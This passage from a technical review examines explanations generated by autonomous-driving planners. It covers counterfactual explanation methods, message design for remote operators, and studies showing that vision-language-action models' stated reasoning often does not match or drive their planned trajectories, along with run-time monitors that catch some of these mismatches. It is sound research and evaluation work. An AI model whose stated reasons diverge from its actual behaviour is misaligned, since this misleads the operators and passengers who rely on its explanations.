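The last step finds two kinds of reason for an action, the car's purpose and outside causes. To find the purpose, CEMA subtracts the average reward in runs without the action from the average in runs with it, separately for travel time, collisions and other components. The component with the largest difference comes first. To find outside causes, CEMA uses a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) to predict whether the action will occur, based on features such as "vehicle 1 is slowing down". The features with the largest weights rank as the strongest causes. A grammar program then writes the sentence. When a simulated car changed lanes after another had cut in and braked, CEMA gave a shorter journey as the purpose and the slower vehicle as the cause.

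CEMA can also answer contrastive questions, in which a user asks about an action the car never took. It looks for runs that contain that action and compares them with runs that contain the action the car took.

In four simulated driving scenarios, the causes that CEMA selected agreed with explanations written by experts. They still agreed when the researchers added irrelevant traffic, up to 20 vehicles in one scenario. The researchers coded the questions by hand, so these results do not cover errors in interpreting passengers' questions.

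They also tested the explanations on people in the United States, using animated videos of the scenarios. In a first survey, 54 participants wrote 408 explanations of the car's behaviour. In a second, 200 participants rated a mix of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, a difference that could be due to chance. When the survey did not mark which explanations came from CEMA, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant. Trust ratings were 0.11 points higher among participants who had already read explanations, but remained low. These participants had read both human explanations and CEMA's, so the comparison does not isolate CEMA's effect on trust.

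These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seem, not how faithfully they reflect the planner's decisions. The agreement with experts is better evidence about causes, though it covers only four scenarios and one planner. The planner's own prediction model supplied the simulated behaviour, so a mistake in that model could affect the decision and its explanation in the same way.

### AXIS: a language model that questions a simulator

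AXIS, a later method, lets a language model choose which variations to run. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) gave the model a small set of queries. REMOVE deletes a vehicle, ADD inserts one, WHATIF makes a vehicle perform a different manoeuvre, and WHAT returns what a vehicle was doing at a given time. The simulator returns the outcome as text, and the model sends another query or stops. After at most ten rounds, it writes a final explanation. For the van, it might remove the oncoming car, find that the taxi passes, and then make the taxi pass with the car present.

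The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles, some of them hidden from the car or behaving irrationally. They compared its explanations with those the same models gave without a simulator. The paper reports that AXIS raised correctness scores by 7.7 to 17.8 percent, but the averages in its table give gains of about 7 to 21 percent. Explanations from four of the five models made it easier to predict where a vehicle was heading. Predictions of the vehicle's next action improved with explanations from two models and got worse with those from the other three.

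Another language model, Claude 3.5, did all the scoring and made all the predictions. It compared each explanation with one written by the researchers. It marked some explanations down for lacking exact times and distances, details that Gyevnár and colleagues suspect people would consider superfluous. They plan a study with human participants.

Another weakness of the headline scores is that some of AXIS's gain may come from picking the best of several attempts. The researchers reported its best explanation from all rounds, chosen by its preference and correctness scores, while the models without a simulator had no series of explanations to choose from. AXIS also inherits faults from its language models. One model sometimes removed an unrelated vehicle late in the process and based its whole explanation on that last result.

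### When the network has no list of options

Researchers can easily delete a car from a list of objects, but a network that works directly from camera images may have no such list, so they can edit the image instead. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) presents methods that make small, meaningful changes to an image until a model's answer switches from "cannot go left" to "can go left". The edited image shows what would have had to be different for the model's answer to change.

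In one test, 20 participants saw such pictures and 20 did not. Those who saw them predicted the model's decisions correctly 70 percent of the time, against 52 percent for the others. The model also had a hidden flaw, which was that obstacles on both sides of the road affected its decisions about turning right. Sixty-five percent of the participants who saw the pictures noticed the flaw, and nobody in the other group did. The groups were small and the model only classified images, so the result may not apply to a complete driving system.

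Zablocki's later method, GIFT, uses a language model to suggest causes from many edited images, then tests each suggested cause by adding or removing it. In one example, the suggested causes for "cannot turn right" included dense traffic in the left lane and a bright dashboard.

### What an option message should contain

Each option needs an identifier, a statement of its uncertainty, an expiry time and a label for its origin, in addition to its precondition and expected consequence. The following table shows these fields for the taxi. The speed uncertainty of 2 metres per second is again illustrative.

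| Field | Wait | Pass on the left | Take another street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 41-A | 41-B | 41-C |
| Precondition | Taxi can stay stopped safely | Oncoming car at least 84 m away; now 60 m, so refused | Gap in both directions |
| Expected consequence | About 20 s delay; queue behind | 5 s in the oncoming lane | About 240 s delay; 8 s in the oncoming lane |
| Uncertainty | Van may stay for minutes | Speed 12 ± 2 m/s, so 70 to 98 m needed | Traffic on the other street unknown |
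| Expiry | Next planning cycle | Next planning cycle; once open, when the gap falls to 84 m | When the van moves, or after 60 s |
| Origin | Evaluated by planner | Evaluated by planner | Travel time calculated; turn not yet checked |

Each option has to keep the same identifier. If the screen reorders its list while the operator is reading, "option 2" could change from waiting to passing. Autoware's *Cooperation* handles a similar problem by giving each situation that needs a decision an identifier that does not change until the situation is completed or cancelled. That interface is not yet released.

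The uncertainty field shows how easily a small error can change whether an option meets a threshold. If the oncoming car is 84 metres away and travelling at 14 metres per second, it arrives in six seconds and leaves a margin of one second. A message that reported only "passing available" would omit that margin. The expiry time matters just as much, because an option open for three seconds may close before an operator finishes reading about it.

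The origin field records whether the planner evaluated an option during the drive, a simulator tested it later, or a language model composed it. For example, a language model might add "reverse into the driveway behind the taxi". That option may be sensible, but nobody has checked whether the driveway is wide enough or whether a cyclist is behind the taxi. Without the origin field, it would look as well supported as the pass for which the planner calculated a margin.

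Existing software has some of these fields. *SafetyFactor*, a ROS message format for robot software, holds an object's identifier and predicted path, the start and end of the period in which a collision could occur, and a safe-or-unsafe flag. It has no field for expiry or origin. Autoware stores an identifier, a safety flag, a time stamp, and the distances to the start and finish of a manoeuvre. The time stamp shows how old the assessment is, but the reader still has to know how long it remains valid. Another Autoware interface, in *Planning factors*, has a field for details of the planner's reasons, but the default implementation leaves it empty.

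### How a message can favour one option

A message can push an operator towards one option even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a gap has opened and passing is now allowed. One screen might list "Pass on the left: saves about four minutes" and then "Wait: delay unknown". Another might list "Wait: no exposure to oncoming traffic" and then "Pass on the left: five seconds in the oncoming lane". The four minutes on the first screen is the time saved compared with taking the detour, which makes the saving look far larger than it would compared with a 20-second wait.

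Sorting the options by a combined score has a similar effect, because the top option looks like a recommendation. The operator may not know that the order depends on someone's decision to count a second in the oncoming lane as four seconds of delay. Reporting delay and time in the oncoming lane separately lets the operator weigh them differently.

Omissions are harder to notice. With the method of Jose and colleagues, the explanation includes only a cost that is lower for the chosen manoeuvre. Suppose the van's driver has disappeared and the expected wait has grown to 300 seconds. The total cost is now 320 for waiting and 272 for rerouting, so rerouting ranks higher. The message would report that the detour saves 60 seconds but omit the three extra seconds in the oncoming lane, which an operator might well object to.

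The ship study gives a small example of what a cost formula can miss. Four experienced officers watched four simulated encounters and accepted or declined the system's proposed manoeuvre. In one encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of them declined. They wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that would break a collision-avoidance rule, but the planner's costs had no term for an agreement between crews. Three of the four also preferred to select the alternative for comparison themselves. Four people are too few to show how operators generally behave, but their preference suggests a simple safeguard against a slanted list of alternatives. The system could let the operator choose the alternative, then show every cost on which it does better or worse than the proposed manoeuvre.

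## Does the explanation match what made the car act?

A well-filled option message can still give the wrong reason for the car's action. Researchers look for such errors with two tests, agreement and dependence. The agreement test checks whether the text matches the planned trajectory. If the text is "Wait behind the van", for example, the trajectory should keep the taxi where it is. The dependence test checks whether a different text would have led to a different trajectory. Anyone who can read the output can check agreement, but to check dependence, an engineer has to change the text, run the planner again and compare the two trajectories.

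Suppose a VLA model generates "Wait behind the van" and then a matching plan to stand still. An engineer replaces the sentence with "Pass the van on the left" and keeps the camera images the same. If the model still plans to stand still, the sentence had little influence on the stop, and the model presumably reacted to the images directly. If the planned trajectory goes left, the sentence does influence the driving.

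A model that passes both tests can still generate an explanation that gives the van as the reason for stopping when the car stopped for a person behind the van. To check the reason, researchers have to change the scene, for example by removing the van from the images.

### What happens when researchers edit the text

In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, reported experiments of all these kinds in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They examined the VLA models AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a dataset of driving scenes with language annotations, and ran AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models on 349 scenes from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

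For each scene, they first recorded the text and trajectory that the model produced by itself. Then they put an edited text in place of the original and let the model plan again, with the same images, speed history and random seed. A model may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone, so they also repeated the run with a paraphrase. The effect of an edit is the difference between the two reactions:

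Δ = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrased, original)

Here *D* is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. If changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the change in meaning is 0.6 metres.

Two of the five edits removed the meaning, by deleting the text or replacing it with filler of the same length. The other three substituted a different decision. For comparison, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far the trajectory moved. The table gives the average effects in metres.

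| Change | AutoVLA, DriveLM | ORION, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Insert filler | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite the decision freely | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision with a template | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
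| Blank the cameras | 2.37 | 2.41 | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

Of the four models, Alpamayo 1.5 responded most to changes in meaning. Rewriting its decision had 19.46 percent as much effect as blanking its cameras. For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with nonsense had 15.65 percent of the camera effect on average, but changing its meaning had only 3.26 percent. These two models seem to need some text in the usual place, but the decision it contains seems to matter much less. They may drive worse without text because they never trained without it, although the study did not test that.

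Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text is only weakly coupled to the driving. This is true relative to the cameras, but blanking the cameras is a severe intervention, and a fifth of its effect can still matter on a road. In Alpamayo 1.5, the rewritten decision moved the end of the trajectory an average of 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did. If that movement were sideways, it could put a car across the centre line. The average does not separate sideways movement from a change in speed, or show whether the trajectory moved a little in most scenes or a lot in a few.

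Alpamayo 1.5 also hardly changed its plan when the researchers deleted its text, so it can apparently plan from the images and speed history alone. But the plan changed noticeably when they inserted false text that contradicted those inputs.

The researchers tested the models' stated reasons by erasing objects mentioned in them, using image-editing software that also removes shadows and reflections. They discarded pictures in which traces of the object remained, which left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. None of the new texts mentioned the missing object as present or relevant, which is good evidence that the texts respond to what the cameras show.

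But the new trajectory did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had generated text saying it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the truck disappeared, the new text said it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same. The study gives examples of such cases but does not report how often they occur.

### Agreement without dependence

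Manalu and colleagues ran the agreement test on the unedited outputs. They selected scenes in which, according to the text, the car would move left or right, then checked which side of its starting line the trajectory ended on.

| Model and dataset | Text and endpoint on the same side | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
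| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

The ranking is almost the reverse of the one for dependence. AutoVLA's text predicted its direction in 93 percent of the DriveLM scenes, although changing the text's meaning barely moved its trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5 responded most to changes in meaning, but its text predicted its direction in only 46 percent of scenes, no better than a coin toss.

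An explanation can match a car's action without influencing it, because both can result from the same input. AutoVLA receives camera images and a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left at a junction can lead the model to write "turn left" and, separately, to plan a left turn. When a researcher changes the written sentence to "turn right", the trajectory hardly moves, because the instruction and the images still indicate a left turn.

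The distances in the study support this reading. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" trajectories ended about seven metres apart on DriveLM. If the sentence alone chose between them, reversing it should move the endpoint about that far. On average, the free rewrite moved the endpoint 0.39 metres more than a paraphrase did. The comparison is rough because that average includes scenes in which the rewrite changed only the speed, but the gap is large.

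The result for Alpamayo 1.5 is possible because a model's trajectory can depend partly on its text without following it. The sentence can shift the trajectory to the left while the images and the car's recent motion shift it to the right by a larger amount.

### Is the sideways endpoint a fair measure?

The sideways endpoint is a reasonable measure for a turn at a junction, because the car ends up many metres to one side. But Alpamayo's texts often describe a "nudge", a sideways shift of perhaps a metre within the lane or just over its edge. The measure can fail in two ways for a nudge.

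A trajectory's endpoint may not show a nudge, because the nudge may be over by then. For example, if the taxi moves left to pass a bin and returns to the middle of its lane within the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans, the endpoint shows no leftward movement.

The endpoint measure can also mislead when the road bends. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a scene in which Alpamayo 1.5 generated an explanation that the car would nudge left because a bin protruded into its lane. The lane curved right, so the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which the endpoint measure would count as a contradiction. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, a leftward nudge of 1.5 metres that matched the explanation.

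Bends can also hide a real difference between the medians. Suppose road geometry scatters the endpoints with a standard deviation of five metres. With about 77 scenes on each side, chance would typically shift the gap between the medians by about a metre, as much as the nudge. A gap of 0.01 metres is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Yu and colleagues judged 100 outputs of the same model by hand, with the road in view, and found that the trajectory matched the text in 74. Their sample came from a simulator, included decisions about speed and left out texts that misdescribed the scene, so this figure does not replace the 71 of 155. But it suggests that the endpoint measure understates how often Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory matches its text. Even so, 26 mismatches in 100 is too many for a remote operator to rely on the text to know what the car will do.

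### The decoupling hypothesis

In an earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) questioned whether generated reasoning contributes to planning at all. Their Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis is that current training teaches a model to plan mainly from its text inputs, namely the car's speed, recent positions and route. Under this hypothesis, the reasoning is a by-product that sounds sensible but does not cause the plan.

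To test it, the researchers built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples taken from the recorded drives in nuPlan. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each sample, using accurate data about the scene and the path the human driver went on to take. The researchers then trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different inputs or outputs missing. They scored each version's three-second plans out of 100, both in an open loop (comparing the plan with the human's recorded path) and in a closed loop (letting the plan move a simulated car).

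| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images and text inputs | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Reasoning and images, but no speed, history or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the reasoning or the images did not hurt performance, but removing the text inputs hurt it a great deal. A test on which a model does as well without images as with them is a poor test of driving. Over three seconds, most cars carry on much as before, so speed and recent positions are enough to predict the path. Song and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the benchmark. The comparison therefore cannot show whether reasoning would help in scenes where the model needs the images, such as the one with the van.

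They also tested whether the finished model's plan depends on its reasoning. They replaced the decision in the reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model complete the plan. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. Manalu and colleagues object that comparing differently trained models does not show whether one particular model uses its own text. The swap partly answers that objection, but the score does not measure how far the trajectory moved, and two different trajectories can both score well.

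In other experiments, the researchers altered the text inputs. When they added a false sideways velocity of 10 percent of the car's speed, the end of the planned trajectory moved by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the added velocity alone would have carried the car. When they mirrored the recorded history from left to right, the trajectory switched to the opposite side. In every sample they inspected, the reasoning still supported the correct direction while the trajectory went the other way. These are strong examples of the reasoning and the trajectory disagreeing, though working sensors would rarely produce inputs that contradict each other in this way.

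Two of Song and colleagues' supporting arguments are weaker. In the network's last layer, 27 percent of the plan's attention went to the text inputs, 19 percent to the reasoning and less than 2 percent to the images. They describe planning and reasoning as almost entirely disconnected, but 19 percent is not close to zero, and attention is an unreliable measure of influence. They also found that reinforcement learning did not restore the link. However, they rewarded the model for position, speed and answer format, not for making its plan follow its reasoning, so there was little reason to expect the training to restore it.

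The hypothesis fits AutoVLA and ORION better than Alpamayo 1.5, whose trajectory responds to the meaning of its reasoning. Yu and colleagues report that another study, VLADriveBench, found the same difference in a simulator, where Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influenced its actions but ORION's did not. Decoupling therefore looks like a common outcome of training that doesn't occur in every model that writes before it plans.

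### Rewards for consistent reasoning

One remedy is to reward a model during training when its text matches its trajectory, as NVIDIA did with its agreement reward. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues extended this to the whole chain of reasoning in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026). They argue that reasoning can be functional, meaning that it improves the driving, without being faithful.

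They first compared two Alpamayo models, one trained by imitation and one with further reinforcement learning. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two models' texts differed and whether each fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often improved the trajectory even where the text stayed the same or got worse, so better driving did not indicate better explanations.

For their remedy, they trained a second model, called Pinocchio, to judge five links in a planner's output:

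- whether the description fits the camera image;
- whether the justification follows from the description;
- whether the decision follows from the justification;
- whether the trajectory carries out the decision;
- whether the trajectory also fits the justification.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the training examples, and Pinocchio matched Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87 percent. The researchers then trained their own planner on scenes from the United States, with Pinocchio's judgments as part of the reward, and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

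| Training | All five links consistent | Trajectory carries out decision | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 60.1% | 6.12 m |
| + reward for path accuracy | 43.4% | 73.6% | 4.17 m |
| + reward for path accuracy and reasoning close to an expert's | 57.5% | 78.3% | 4.28 m |
| + reward for path accuracy and Pinocchio's five links | 61.4% | 82.5% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio gave the most consistent outputs, but its path error was almost 4 percent larger than with path accuracy alone (the study reports about 5 percent). Nearly four in ten outputs still contained at least one broken link. Gemini also graded the final results, so any of its grading tendencies that Pinocchio had learned would have raised Pinocchio's score.

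The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. They counted how often a model recognised the hazard in its text and planned a suitable response because of it. Their planner did so in 7.6 percent of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6 percent. That is about five successes against three, so the difference, which they present as a 1.6-fold improvement, could easily be chance.

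Rewards of this kind improve agreement but may not improve dependence. Foutter and colleagues say that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. If the trajectory came from the text alone, the two would always fit together, but they can also fit when the text only predicts the trajectory, as it may under NVIDIA's agreement reward. Foutter and colleagues' formal definition of faithfulness requires the dependence test, in which overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must produce a right turn, with no other route by which the image can restore the original plan. They did not run that intervention on the planner they trained with Pinocchio.

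According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 model they tested had only imitation training, while Alpamayo 1.5 also had reinforcement learning. In the KAIST tests, inserting another scene's decision moved Alpamayo-R1's output by 0.07 metres and Alpamayo 1.5's by 0.48 metres. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made the output depend more on the decision, but the comparison covers one pair of models and does not separate the effect of the agreement reward from those of the other rewards.

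### Training on decisions the driver did not take

Recorded driving makes it easy for a planner to ignore its own text, because each scene comes with only one decision and one path. The planner can learn the path from the scene without using the decision. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, November 2026) removed that shortcut by giving the planner several correct answers for the same scene.

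Their model first chooses one of four speed decisions (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) with a target, such as the speed to reach. A small learned table converts this decision into a numerical code, which the planner uses to generate the trajectory. For training, the researchers took each expert trajectory recorded in the simulator and changed the speed along its path to make a version for each of the other decisions. They discarded versions in which the car would hit something or break a traffic rule. The images are identical in all versions, so the planner can only determine which trajectory to produce from the decision.

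They measure agreement with what they call the say-do gap:

SD = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[Φ(*a*ₜ) ≠ *d*ₜ]

For each of *N* frames, *d*ₜ is the stated decision, *a*ₜ is the planned trajectory and Φ is a fixed rule that assigns a decision to a trajectory. The bracket is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, so SD is the share of frames with a mismatch. The rule assigns "stop" if the plan ends below 0.5 metres per second, "slow" or "accelerate" if the speed falls or rises by more than 1 metre per second, and "keep" otherwise. Suppose the taxi is travelling at 5 metres per second and the stated decision is "slow". The frame counts as a match if the planned speed is 3.8 metres per second, but as a mismatch if it is 4.2, even though the taxi would still slow a little.

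Commit2Drive had a say-do gap of 1.8 percent, compared with 83.5 percent for MindDrive, the earlier model it builds on. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the 1.8 percent comes from a subset of ten routes. On the same set of recorded frames, Commit2Drive's gap was 0.4 percent and MindDrive's was 66.4 percent. Part of MindDrive's gap comes from fine distinctions between speeds, since its own vocabulary had to fit the four categories. When the researchers checked only whether the car was yielding (stopping or slowing), MindDrive's gap shrank to 19.8 percent and Commit2Drive's to 0.8 percent. The mismatches could still be serious. In one simulated scene, MindDrive's stated speed was slow or moderate for five frames while its plan was to accelerate, and the car then hit a pedestrian.

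Commit2Drive also passes the dependence test. When the researchers forced a different decision, the trajectory followed it in at least 99 percent of frames, compared with 27 to 30 percent for MindDrive. The extra trajectories were the main reason. Without them, the say-do gap rose from 2.0 to 25.0 percent in a version trained by imitation.

An earlier model, SimLingo, shows that such training ties the planner only to the text used in that training. SimLingo learned from simulated alternative futures, but its developers paired these with outside instructions rather than the model's own commentary. Zhang and colleagues found that its trajectory followed an instruction in nearly all frames but followed a changed commentary far less often, and its say-do gap was 49.3 percent.

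Driving improved less than consistency did. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, Commit2Drive scored 78.50 for driving (progress along the route, reduced for traffic offences) and completed 55.91 percent of routes successfully. MindDrive scored 73.24 and 46.59 percent when the researchers ran it themselves, but its developers had reported 78.04 and 55.09 percent. Commit2Drive's gain over those published figures is less than one point on each measure. SimLingo, trained on a different dataset, reached 85.07 and 67.27 percent despite its much larger say-do gap, so a car can drive comparatively well in a simulator while its text is often wrong.

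Zhang and colleagues state that the constraint is "learned and not guaranteed". Training penalizes a mismatch between the plan and the stated decision, but nothing rejects a mismatched plan when the car is driving. Because Φ is a fixed rule, software could check every plan against the stated decision, as they note, but they did not use such a check in their results.

The consistency also applies only within a single plan. The model makes a new plan at every step, and a later plan can replace the decision before the car has carried it out. The researchers compared the stated decision with what the car went on to do and found a mismatch in 52.4 percent of frames. A passenger who read "slowing down" and watched the speed for three seconds would often see something else. The decision also doesn't include a reason, so a passenger who read "Stop within 16 metres" wouldn't learn from it what the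 car was stopping for.

### Checking each plan while the car drives

A run-time monitor checks each output for mismatches without changing the model. Yu and colleagues built several and tried them on Alpamayo 1.5. They collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory in the AlpaSim simulator and first judged whether each text was usable, meaning that it fitted the scene, proposed something safe and made sense. Fifty of the 150 texts failed, 43 of them because they described something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Texts about keeping the lane were usable in 61 of 75 cases, but texts about changing lanes were usable in only 16 of 42.

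They then ran the monitors on the 100 usable texts, 26 of which did not match their trajectories. One monitor used fixed rules to translate the text and the trajectory into actions from the same list. The others had an AI model judge whether the two matched, giving it either just the text and trajectory or also the car's position relative to its lane.

| Monitor | Mismatches found, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Median time per check |
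|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, trajectory only | 18 | 15 | not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane position | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with lane position | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Jev 1.14, with lane position | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Lane position helped every judge, mainly by keeping them from mistaking a bend for a manoeuvre. The rule-based monitor did badly, which also matters for NVIDIA's training because Yu and colleagues modelled the monitor on the check behind NVIDIA's agreement reward. They had to reconstruct that check from a description and may not have matched it exactly. But if the original misses mismatches at a similar rate, an agreement score of 0.83 is weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

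Speed is the main obstacle to using these monitors in a car. Alpamayo makes ten plans a second. Of the judges the researchers timed, only Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of writing an answer, came close to that pace. It raised a false alarm on 30 percent of matching pairs, which would mean about three false alarms a second in the car. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms but misses more mismatches. With a small model as the judge, it raised the share of correct alarms from 58 to 88 percent and lowered the share of mismatches found from 88 to 60 percent.

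A mismatch is a useful warning sign. The researchers judged 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories to be unsafe, but only 2 of the 74 that matched. However, the monitor misses an unsafe plan if the trajectory follows its text. In one of the unusable texts, Alpamayo generated a plan to "nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" while a car was approaching in the opposite lane. A trajectory that followed this text would pass the check.

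Monitors therefore catch explanations that disagree with the trajectory, but they cannot test whether the trajectory depends on the explanation, because they compare only one text with one trajectory and not with what the model would have planned given a different text. Monitoring also leaves the model unchanged, so any benefit has to come from what the car does after an alarm, such as planning again or withholding the explanation from the operator's screen. Yu and colleagues ran their monitors on recorded outputs, so they could not measure whether either response would make the driving safer.

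## Why should an explanation not be an input to control?

If the taxi's software sent every explanation to the planner as well as to the screen, a wrong or vague sentence about the van could make the taxi move at the wrong moment.

### What could go wrong behind the van

The planner may have stopped because someone might be behind the van, while the message gives the oncoming car as the reason. If the planner uses the message to decide when to move off, it will pull out as soon as that car has passed, even if someone is still behind the van. The text did not match the trajectory in about a quarter of the Alpamayo 1.5 outputs that researchers judged by hand. A wrong reason is also harder to spot than a wrong manoeuvre.

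Even an accurate sentence can leave out what the planner needs. A person would understand "Pass the van when the road is clear", but the planner also needs a speed, a length of clear road and a time when the permission ends. The sentence leaves out, for example, the 84 metres of clear road that the taxi needs when the oncoming car is travelling at 12 metres per second. *DME-Driver* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that natural language cannot directly control a vehicle and uses a second network to turn sentences into control signals. That network has to supply the missing figures, so it makes much of the decision itself.

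A car can misinterpret even a simple spoken request. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) describes a driver on a highway in China at night who tried to turn off the reading lights in a Lynk & Co Z20 by voice. The car turned off its headlights instead and soon hit a barrier. The manufacturer then changed the software so that drivers can turn off the headlights only by hand. The driver had given a command, not an explanation, but a planner that accepted explanations would depend on the same kind of interpretation.

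A message can also be out of date by the time the planner receives it. VLAD, a research system from Gifu University and the car-parts maker DENSO, took 3.4 seconds to generate a long explanation and almost 0.9 seconds to generate a short one (Gariboldi, Tokida and colleagues, *VLAD*, 2025). Suppose the next oncoming car is 120 metres away when a model starts to write "There is room to pass". After 3.4 seconds the car is only 79 metres away, and the taxi needs 84 metres to pass. A short explanation would arrive when the car is about 109 metres away, which leaves the taxi two seconds to start passing.

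Another danger is that the planner may treat its own text as new evidence. Suppose the camera images put the odds that the oncoming lane is clear at 3:1, or 75 percent. If the model then writes "The oncoming lane is clear" and the planner counts this sentence as a separate observation of equal weight, the odds rise to 9:1. After one more cycle they reach 27:1, or 96 percent, although the cameras have detected nothing new. A planner can safely use its previous trajectory to keep its movements smooth, because that trajectory records what the planner intended and adds no claim about the road.

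Free text also makes it harder to write a safety case, the developer's argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Engineers can test each of 20 fixed instructions in many scenes, but they can't test all 10³⁰ ten-word sequences that a 1,000-word vocabulary allows. Blocking the known bad ones leaves gaps. Ismail reports that after the headlight crash, owners of other electric cars found that most blocked a direct command to switch off the headlights, but some models accepted a vaguer one about "all lights". Text from the scene or from riders can also influence a language model. Alex Kendall, who heads the British developer Wayve, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that developers can't just "pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He wants an architecture that supports a safety case.

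Using an explanation as an input to control also makes it unclear who is responsible for a manoeuvre. If "The taxi can pass on the left" is only information, the operator is responsible for any request to pass, and the ADS is responsible for checking the request and carrying it out. If the planner also treats the sentence as permission, the taxi may pull out while the operator is still reading. The decision record would then show that the sentence caused the manoeuvre and that nobody ordered it.

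Better models could weaken the objections about accuracy and speed, but the problems of double counting and responsibility would remain even if every sentence were true. The objection about testing applies much less to templates than to free text, but a template message would usually just give the planner its own variables back in a less exact form.

### The case for language in control

A language model may detect something that the planner has no variable for. For example, it might recognise that the van's driver is closing the rear doors and about to leave, which would make waiting better than a detour. People can also state some wishes more easily in words than on a map. If the planner receives none of this information, the car may drive worse and serve its passengers less well.

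Researchers have given language a direct role in driving for several years. *LMDrive* (Shao, 2024) presented a model that turned spoken-style instructions and sensor data directly into control signals. In April 2024, Wayve introduced LINGO-2, which *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2* (Wood, 2024) describes as the first vision-language-action (VLA) model tested on public roads. IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary* describes a drive through central London in which LINGO-2 changed lanes, slowed for traffic and stopped at red lights while generating a commentary. The model could also respond to prompts such as "pull over" or "turn right". The article gives no measurements of how well it did so, and notes that Wayve planned more research on the safety of controlling a car with language.

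DME-Driver and VLAD provide measurements. In DME-Driver, one model generates a description of the scene, a statement of where a driver should look, and a decision. A text encoder converts these into numbers, and the driving network combines them with its camera features. It adds the result to the original features instead of replacing them, so the text can shift the plan but the images still affect it. Training also penalised control signals that departed from the stated decision.

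VLAD gives its planner much less information. Its language model produces a direction from a fixed list, such as "go straight" or "turn left", and a separate written reason, but only the direction reaches the planner. The table compares both systems with the same kind of planner without a language model.

| Version | Collision rate | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| DME-Driver: planner alone | 0.31% | 1.03 m |
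| DME-Driver: with generated text | 0.27% | 0.97 m |
| DME-Driver: with reference text | 0.28% | 0.94 m |
| VLAD: planner alone | 0.22% | 0.72 m |
| VLAD: with lightly trained language model | 0.29% | 1.11 m |
| VLAD: with fully trained language model | 0.15% | 0.94 m |

Language guidance reduced collisions in both studies, by almost a third in VLAD. But the gain in DME-Driver was small, and replacing the generated text with reference text hardly changed it, so better text alone may not reduce collisions much further. VLAD's path error rose, which Gariboldi and colleagues attribute to more cautious driving than in the human recordings. This is plausible, but confirming it would require tests in which the planned path moves the car, which they list as future work.

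The language model in the lightly trained version of VLAD chose the right direction in only 44 percent of cases, and with this poor guidance the system collided more often than the planner did alone. The fully trained version chose correctly in 91 percent of cases, which still leaves about one wrong direction in eleven.

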